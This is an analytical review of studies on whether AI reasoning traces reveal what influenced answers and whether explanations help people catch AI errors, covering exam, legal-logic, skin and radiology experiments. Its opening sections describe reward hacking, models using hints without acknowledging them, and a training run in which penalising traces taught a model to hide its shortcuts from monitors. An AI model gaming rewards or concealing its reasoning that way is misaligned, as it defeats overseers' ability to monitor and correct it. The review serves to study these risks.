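METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises a more practical objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the trace (also called the chain of thought, or CoT) as a scratchpad for working through a problem rather than an account of what influenced the answer. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but if it has to work through several steps to understand a hint, it needs the scratchpad, and the steps should appear there.

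To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One hint was a programmer's note giving the expected answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin, plus 4,002. A model that read the note and answered "4,056" had almost certainly used it.

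METR examined 21,272 runs in which the hint was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three runs plausibly included neither the steps nor a mention of the hint, and METR says it may have misclassified even those.

This result depends on accepting a trace that either shows the steps or acknowledges the hint. If the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a trace that shows 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23 passes, even if it misstates where those numbers came from. When METR required the trace to mention the hint, models were not reliably faithful, even with complex hints. METR also repeated Anthropic's original test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error. The two groups therefore agree on the facts but disagree about how much a trace has to contain to be useful.

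METR then tested directly whether the traces were useful. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the hint, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with a hint and 96.2 per cent of the runs without one. It did almost as well when the hint was trivial and the trace was unfaithful, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without the working to support it.

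These figures are impressive, but if a developer used such a detector to look for rare misconduct, most of the traces it flagged would be honest. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a hidden shortcut. Out of 100,000 runs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 shortcuts and wrongly flag about 3,800 honest runs. Reviewers would have to check about 39 flagged traces for every real case they found.

The results also carry over better to some tasks than to others. METR had to write a somewhat unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints reliably, and it chose problems the models couldn't solve without them. A question about a notice period is much easier. A model can answer "two months" without any working, so its trace might not show whether it followed the neighbour.

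The case for reading traces is stronger for long tasks. Across a broad set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the trace did better than monitors that were given only the model's actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Anthropic found that unfaithful traces were longer, but both findings can be true because a long trace can omit one hint and still contain plenty of other evidence.

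Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They also warn that traces may become less informative, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect the traces.

### How training can spoil a trace

In training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that writes code might produce a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Models often describe such shortcuts openly in their reasoning traces, so developers may be tempted to penalise traces that mention them.

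Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning can lead it to stop taking the shortcut, or to keep taking it without mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, training favours the second outcome. Similarly, staff disciplined for writing "skipped the check" in their case notes might keep skipping the check and stop recording it.

Google has described a case of this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

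During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who monitored only the traces might have concluded that the problem was going away.

These figures compound. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 per cent is a rise in their number, about 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with 46 of the 126 at the end. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80.

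In a similar Google run where the traces were hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although it comes from a single pair of runs. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

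Leaving the trace alone doesn't guarantee it will be informative. Young reports that Anthropic's researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct results made traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

### Newer models write down less of their reasoning

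METR's argument depends on the assumption that models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Which tasks are hard enough to require this depends on the model, and METR tested models from 2025 or earlier. As models get better at reasoning without text, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves as the initial training on text improves. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up, though they measured the change indirectly and call their measures imperfect. The finding is still uncomfortable because the cause is ordinary progress in building better models, which no developer is likely to give up.

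The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, similarly warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor have weakened since then, some faster than the institute had expected.

### What a summary removes

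Researchers in these studies read complete traces, but most users see only a summary, which can leave out the reason for an answer even when the trace includes it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70 per cent of traces acknowledge a hint that changed the answer, and that the summary keeps the acknowledgement in half of those cases. The user would then learn about the hint in 35 per cent of all cases. In the other 65 per cent, she could not tell whether the hint was missing from the trace or only from the summary.

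The final answer is an even poorer guide than the trace. Young searched traces and answers separately for words connected with the hints. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the traces contained such words, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. These rough word counts are not enough to support Young's interpretation that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Answers are supposed to be short, so a model may leave out the hint along with other details, but the user doesn't see it in either case.

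Summaries also make METR's result less reassuring. Its detector worked from the full trace, where missing or misplaced steps could reveal a shortcut. A summary leaves out steps on purpose, so a gap is no longer evidence of a shortcut. It may also reduce a trace full of hesitation and abandoned attempts to a tidy paragraph, and the adviser would lose a useful sign that the model had struggled. Even a complete trace helps only if people read it critically.

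Companies can still monitor the full traces of their own models, as can outside evaluators if a company gives them access, but the adviser has only the chat window. She can repeat part of the hint experiment by deleting the sentence about the neighbour and asking again in a new conversation. She needs to ask several times with the sentence and several times without it, because answers vary anyway. If the model drafts "two months" nine times out of ten with the sentence and three times out of ten without it, the neighbour's opinion is probably influencing the answer, even if the summary doesn't mention it. This test only detects influences she has thought of, and ten identical answers could all be wrong.

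## Exam answers with and without explanations

The housing adviser has to accept or reject each answer the model drafts. Several research teams have put people in that position and counted how many wrong answers the participants accepted with and without an explanation. Palod and colleagues used problems that their participants could follow but probably not solve, so the participants had little besides the explanation by which to judge an answer.

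### Eight problems, half of them answered wrongly

The participants were high-school graduates from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judged the language model DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

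The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, another saw it with R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw it with a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The other two groups saw the answer with an explanation that a different model wrote afterward. One of these groups got a one-sided justification, and the other got a two-sided explanation with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

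| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 6 | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 44% |
| One-sided justification | 74% | 58% | 16 | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

The third column is the false acceptance rate. The last column is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates, so it would be about zero for people who guessed.

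The paper also reports precision and recall, which can be used to check the false acceptance rates. With the trace, people accepted 76.0 per cent of the right answers (recall), and 57.9 per cent of the answers they accepted were right (precision). Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they would therefore accept 76 / 0.579 = 131, of which 55 would be wrong, a false acceptance rate of 55 per cent. The same calculation gives 53 per cent for the answer alone, 52 for the summary, 58 for the one-sided justification and 47 for the two-sided explanation. These rates are all within about a percentage point of those in the table, and probably differ because the two sets of figures leave out different participants.

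Each condition had roughly 95 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a percentage near 50 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 95), or about 5 points, and each false acceptance rate has a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin for a comparison of two conditions is about 14 points, which is more than the largest difference between any two false acceptance rates, 11 points (58 against 47 per cent). The true margins are wider because each person supplied four of the judgments. Two of the four wrong answers were also the same for everybody, so the rates depend heavily on how convincing those two were.

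Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone. In their data, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest that these participants knew too little to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without more information. This is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations helped.

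The paper also concludes that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but its results support this only for right answers. People who saw a trace or a one-sided justification accepted more of the right answers, by 15 and 14 points respectively, which is just outside the margin of error. The trace did not change how many wrong answers they accepted, and the 4-point rise with the justification could easily be chance. The paper claims that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full trace produced the same 21-point gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers and the same 60 per cent of correct judgments. The safest reading is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers and that no explanation clearly changed this.

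Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer. They said it did for 83 per cent of the one-sided justifications, but for only 57 per cent of R1's actual traces. The model that wrote the justifications was given only the question and R1's answer.

Knowing the subject seems to have helped people judge answers more than any explanation did. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who said they could not solve the problem. The 80 per cent figure comes from a small number of judgments.

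### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Before answering each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta. The responses included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four types once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

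| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

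The explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The second increase is small enough to be doubtful on its own, but it fits an older finding. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested pre-chatbot AI systems that were about as accurate as the people they advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not increase the gains people made from the advice alone.

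Sources were more useful, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links led to real and relevant pages, which users can't count on outside an experiment. People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were already being more careful.

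Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it didn't. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions could account for some of the difference.

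### Law-school questions

In one experiment, explanations helped people both to use an AI's right answers and to correct its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and technology students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly. The researchers assigned 20 students to each condition and paid them for each correct answer.

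| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Students' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student who copied all the model's answers would have scored 60 per cent. Only the group that saw the model's explanations scored higher. To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and pick the right option from the remaining three. A 47.5 per cent correction rate therefore means the false acceptance rate was at most 52.5 per cent.

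The experiment is small, but the effect is large. Each correction rate is based on 80 judgments, so the 20-point rise has a margin of error of about 15 points. The 27-point rise in agreement with right answers is well above its margin of about 10 points. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall scores, so one may be a copying error, but further tests support the improvement in the overall score.

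The instructions for the explanations may account for some of this success. Cohen and colleagues asked the model to write one or two sentences about each answer option and how it related to the argument, and showed these to the students. This is closer to a two-sided explanation than to a one-sided justification. Students could compare the reasons given for the chosen option with those for the other options, and check them all against a short argument on the same screen.

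The same team also tested picture puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Explanations in words brought no measurable benefit on these puzzles. People who saw them agreed with 84 per cent of the right answers but corrected only 16 per cent of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate test with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the model's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49 per cent.

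People can check a written explanation more easily against an argument than against a picture of shapes. That could explain the contrast, but the puzzle study also used different models and different instructions for the explanations, and Cohen and colleagues accept that they can't isolate the cause.

### Can the reader check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They give the example of a maze. If an AI system reports that the maze has a way out, you have to solve it yourself or trust the system. If the system draws the route, you can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because a bad route doesn't show that no good one exists.

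On this theory, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for the decision. The route is useful even if the system found it by some other method. An accurate account of the system's internal calculation might help someone repair the system, but it wouldn't show that the exit is reachable.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. The explanations allowed it in five tasks, and in all five, people with explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other tasks there was no such gain, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and knowing that an explanation had helped could have made them more likely to classify it as checkable.

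The theory fits the exam problems well. One problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The right answer was π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47, and the other options were about 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7. The trace and the justification both used a symmetry argument and then integration by parts, so neither helps a reader who has forgotten how to integrate.

A reader could check the answer much more easily by estimating the integral, which is the area under a curve. This curve never rises above 0.55, as a plot would confirm, and the interval is 3.14 wide. The area must therefore be less than 0.55 × 3.14, or about 1.7, which rules out every option except 0.47. An explanation like this is unrelated to how R1 found the answer, but it would let many more people judge the answer.

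Results on easier problems support the same conclusion. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in short solutions to school arithmetic, logic and general knowledge questions, and asked 50 people to find them. People located 95.5 per cent of the errors with plain step-by-step reasoning, but 57 per cent with a format that set out a plan before carrying it out. They also more often thought they saw errors in correct solutions with the second format, although it was the most popular. Each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgments. The plain solutions were only a few steps long, whereas R1's traces on the exam problems ran to several hundred words of calculus.

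Whether people use explanations also depends on effort. According to experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people used explanations more when the task was hard to do without them, and so followed wrong advice less often. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and followed wrong advice more often. People also followed wrong advice less often when they were offered a bonus for good performance.

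The exam study gave participants little financial incentive to check the answers. Half the answers were wrong, so a participant who guessed would earn an average of 12.5 cents per question, while one who checked perfectly would earn 25 cents. The base pay was $3 for about 20 minutes, or $9 an hour. At that rate, the extra 12.5 cents pays for 50 seconds of work, and few people can solve an engineering entrance problem that quickly.

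An explanation can also save time by taking the place of checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to verify details that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. Thirty per cent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation. The group with explanations was quickest, taking 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 33 for the group with paragraphs and 46 for the group with the full article.

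Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81 and 86 per cent. But people with explanations accepted 86.5 per cent of the details, although only 70 per cent were right. These averages imply that they accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong details, compared with 26 per cent for people with the article and 19 per cent for people with the paragraphs. The comparison is a little unfair to explanations in general, because the researchers told participants that a second AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer.

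People look at evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed participants a model's verdict on a factual claim, with two documents a click away on the same screen. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. People used the model's wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39 per cent with a justification and 32 per cent with an explanation of the model's uncertainty, but these differences could be due to chance. Explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. Without one, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one.

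The adviser's equivalent of a route through the maze is the sentence of the statute that sets the notice period, shown next to the draft with a link to the official text. She still has to confirm that it applies to this type of tenancy. Doctors can often compare an explanation with the image, but the comparison also depends on their skill at reading images.

### Two-sided explanations when errors are rare

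Two-sided explanations look promising in the exam study, where half of the answers were wrong, but an earlier experiment shows that they have a drawback when the model is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Another read ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, without a verdict.

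Giving people explanations of both sides instead of one raised the share of claims they judged correctly from 35 to 56 per cent when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when the one-sided explanation was right. The two-sided version was no better than giving people the relevant Wikipedia passages, although the passages took longer to read than a one-sided explanation.

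Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, the two-sided version produces more correct judgments only when 21w is greater than 14(1 − w), or when w is above 40 per cent. The error rate was above 40 per cent in the exam study, but ChatGPT's explanations in this experiment were wrong 22 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way at other error rates, and they may well not.

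One reason for the loss is that a model can write a case against almost anything. The two-sided explanation for the integral above included a warning that the answer would be π²/4 + 2 with the wrong sign on one term. This is true, but it isn't evidence that R1 made that mistake. A reader who can't check the sign may reject a correct answer because of the warning.

Missing an error can be worse than rejecting a right answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the two-sided version loses 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 correct judgments per hundred on right answers and gains 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 on wrong ones. It would then be worth using only if a missed error did at least six times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is probably true when the answer gives a notice period, because a missed error could lead to a tenant losing her flat, while a needless rejection means the adviser spends a few minutes checking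 the statute.

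## Skin and X-ray diagnoses explained to doctors and to the public

A tenant who reads the charity's reply usually has nothing to check it against, while the adviser knows some housing law. Medical researchers have studied both kinds of reader by giving AI diagnoses, with and without explanations, to members of the public and to doctors. Their results suggest that a written explanation persuades people who lack the knowledge to test it, but it is less clear that it helps people who can.

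### Four ways to explain a diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 people without medical training decided whether the mark in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They first read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. An AI system also gave a diagnosis for each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for every participant, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

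One group saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence in it. A second group saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the diagnosis. A third saw three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and a fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers sent its result, right or wrong, to GPT-4V and asked for an explanation. The heat map came from the classifier's calculations, so it was more likely than GPT-4V's text to reflect how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

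With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of explanation.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

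Because there were only two options, anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI. Wrong diagnoses shown with text therefore led an extra 21 per cent of answers to agree with the AI, compared with an extra 15 per cent for those shown with confidence only. The difference between these two increases is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each person saw just two wrong diagnoses.

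The text produced the largest overall gain because the AI was right about 10 photographs in 12 (13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12 = 7.7). If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the AI's help would lower their accuracy once it was wrong more than 39 per cent of the time (13.4 / (13.4 + 21.1)). With confidence only, the threshold would be nearly the same, at 37 per cent. The text seems to have made people follow the AI more without making them much better at telling when to follow it.

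In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that lay people did better overall because the team had trained very good models for this task.

General-purpose chatbots can be much worse at diagnosing skin lesions. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on images of 200 lesions in October 2026. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for about 42 per cent of the lesions, while an image-recognition network from 2015, retrained on skin images, reached 62 per cent. Both chatbots mistook a melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said the patient could go home. The 39 per cent threshold doesn't carry over directly, because choosing among six diagnoses is harder than choosing between two, and even the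 harmless lesions had worried a doctor enough to biopsy them. Still, someone who photographs a mole and asks a chatbot about it shouldn't assume that the answer will be right five times out of six.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI's help mostly reduced false alarms and did little to stop people missing a cancer. It raised accuracy on ordinary moles by about 11 points. Since half the photographs showed moles and half showed melanomas, the overall gain of 6 points implies a rise of only about 1 point on melanomas.

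Lay readers did not seem to judge the text explanations by their quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people still gained 12 points more from text than from heat maps, and 9 points more than from similar photographs.

In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This probably sounded right to participants, who had just read in the guide that asymmetry was a warning sign. But harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, and the guide could not give participants a dermatologist's experience of how irregular they can be.

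### Did the text harm physicians?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a list of options. The AI was correct about 79 per cent of the time.

The AI's help raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 21.5 points, from 11.5 to 33 per cent. The gain was largest, about 26 points, when physicians saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence, and smallest, about 18 points, when they also read the text. The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), since each form of explanation went to only about 38 physicians.

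Physicians still gained with the text, though less, so it would be wrong to report that it made them worse. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any form of explanation, and none of these changes was statistically significant. According to the abstract of the August 2026 *Nature Medicine* version, as it appears on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, experienced physicians "remained resilient" and benefited whether or not the AI was accurate.

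"Resilient" may be too strong a word, because physicians who are right 11.5 per cent of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and then adopts the AI's wrong suggestion of a fungal infection, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. The accuracy figures therefore can't show how often physicians accepted wrong diagnoses.

The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct diagnoses. A physician who always put the AI's diagnosis first would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, but the physicians were right only 33 per cent of the time. This implies that when the AI was correct, they put its diagnosis first in roughly four cases out of ten. A general reluctance to follow the AI would produce much the same figures as skill at spotting its mistakes.

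Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. This measure has a similar weakness, because it can include physicians who ignore the AI completely. If such a physician has an 11.5 per cent chance of getting each case right, and the AI is wrong on two or three of her 12 cases, she has about a 74 per cent chance of getting all of those wrong, so she would probably count as deferential.

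Better evidence on the effect of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians, which avoids the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among them. Part of that difference could come from the students' weaker knowledge of skin disease rather than greater trust in the AI.

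The text had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better when they read it (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist, so this could matter in practice even if her first diagnosis is no better. When the AI was wrong, the text weakened the match between confidence and accuracy for lay people.

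### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Radiologists specialize in reading scans, so they should be well placed to check an explanation of one. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each in late 2025. The radiologists had worked in medicine for 13.6 years on average. Each case combined a few lines about the patient with one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis.

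A control group of 24 had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: an answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

| Output from GPT-4 | Its diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
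| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

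The last column does not support this conclusion when step-by-step explanations are compared with plain answers, because radiologists followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses with both. The explanations look protective only next to the list, which had a remarkably bad effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Naming alternatives therefore does not guarantee critical reading, although two-sided explanations had looked promising with exam problems.

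LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where some of the researchers work, announced that both short answers and lists can lead to misplaced confidence. The figures support this for lists but not for short answers.

If the radiologists weren't better at catching errors, their accuracy may have improved because GPT-4 made fewer of them. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain answers. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about nine times out of ten, so one more right diagnosis could add up to 0.9/20, or 4.5 percentage points, to their average accuracy. That is more than half of the 7.2-point gap between the step-by-step group and the plain-answer group.

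Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. First, they looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every form or wrong in every form. Accuracy was 90 per cent with plain answers, 96 with the list and 94 with step-by-step explanations, and the step-by-step form had no significant effect. Judging by the percentages, only 8 of the 20 cases appear to have remained, and the model must have been right in nearly all of them for accuracy to be this high. This check therefore had little chance of detecting a difference, and it can't show how well people catch errors.

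Second, they fitted a statistical model to all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The step-by-step format still did better than plain answers (p = 0.016), so the format itself may have some effect.

That effect could come from people accepting more of the right diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained an error, radiologists followed it 94 per cent of the time with step-by-step explanations and 81 per cent with plain answers. This improved their accuracy but hardly suggests that they were using the steps to test the diagnosis. These percentages are based on few cases, which differ between the groups.

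The model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. On these 20 cases, a radiologist who always copied the step-by-step diagnosis would have done better than colleagues who used their own judgment. The radiologists had only a short description and one or two images for each case. They could not examine the patient, look at earlier scans or ask for another test, which are some of the ways doctors find out that a diagnosis is wrong.

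The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024, so it was old when the experiment ran. A newer model might be right more often, and its errors might be harder to spot. We can therefore infer little from the 12.2-point gain about what a hospital would get from a current model. Xu and colleagues also used text from a model of that generation.

### Two descriptions of one headache

Patients who consult a chatbot at home also have to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

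| Who worked on the scenario | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person using the model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question, and they may have done worse at identifying the problem. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified it more than 40 per cent of the time.

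When given the full scenario, the models failed to identify the conditions in only about 5 per cent of cases, so most of the missed conditions resulted from the exchange with the user. The models alone chose the wrong next step, such as whether to go to hospital, in almost 44 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell by at least another 12 points when people used them. Even with perfect communication, many people would have received bad advice about what to do next.

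The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems in exchanges between people and chatbots. People often didn't know which details the model needed, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart.

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that she had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised her to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

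Adam Mahdi, who led the research, told Science News that nobody knows why the wording made such a difference. But the second message left out that the headache started suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor would have asked how quickly it came on.

Bean and colleagues did not test explanations, but the case shows why one might not have helped. The model's explanation could have been that headache and sensitivity to light are typical of migraine, which is true and fits what the second person had typed. To find the problem, she would have had to notice that the explanation left out how the headache began, and to know that this mattered.

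In some conversations the model named the right condition and the participant ignored it. Without medical knowledge, people had trouble recognising good advice as well as bad, so trusting the chatbot too much was only part of the problem. The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

### Knowledge to test an explanation against

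Orson Xu, who led the skin study, offers a mechanism that could reconcile these results. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, he argues that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced reader may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. If a text calls a mole's border irregular, a dermatologist can compare the mole with the many harmless ones she has seen. A lay person sees that the border is a little uneven and takes this as confirmation.

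The mechanism has two parts, and one has better evidence than the other. The first is that explanations sway readers who can't test them. The lay people's results support this well, because the text increased both their gains and their losses. The students' greater reliance on the AI is also consistent with it.

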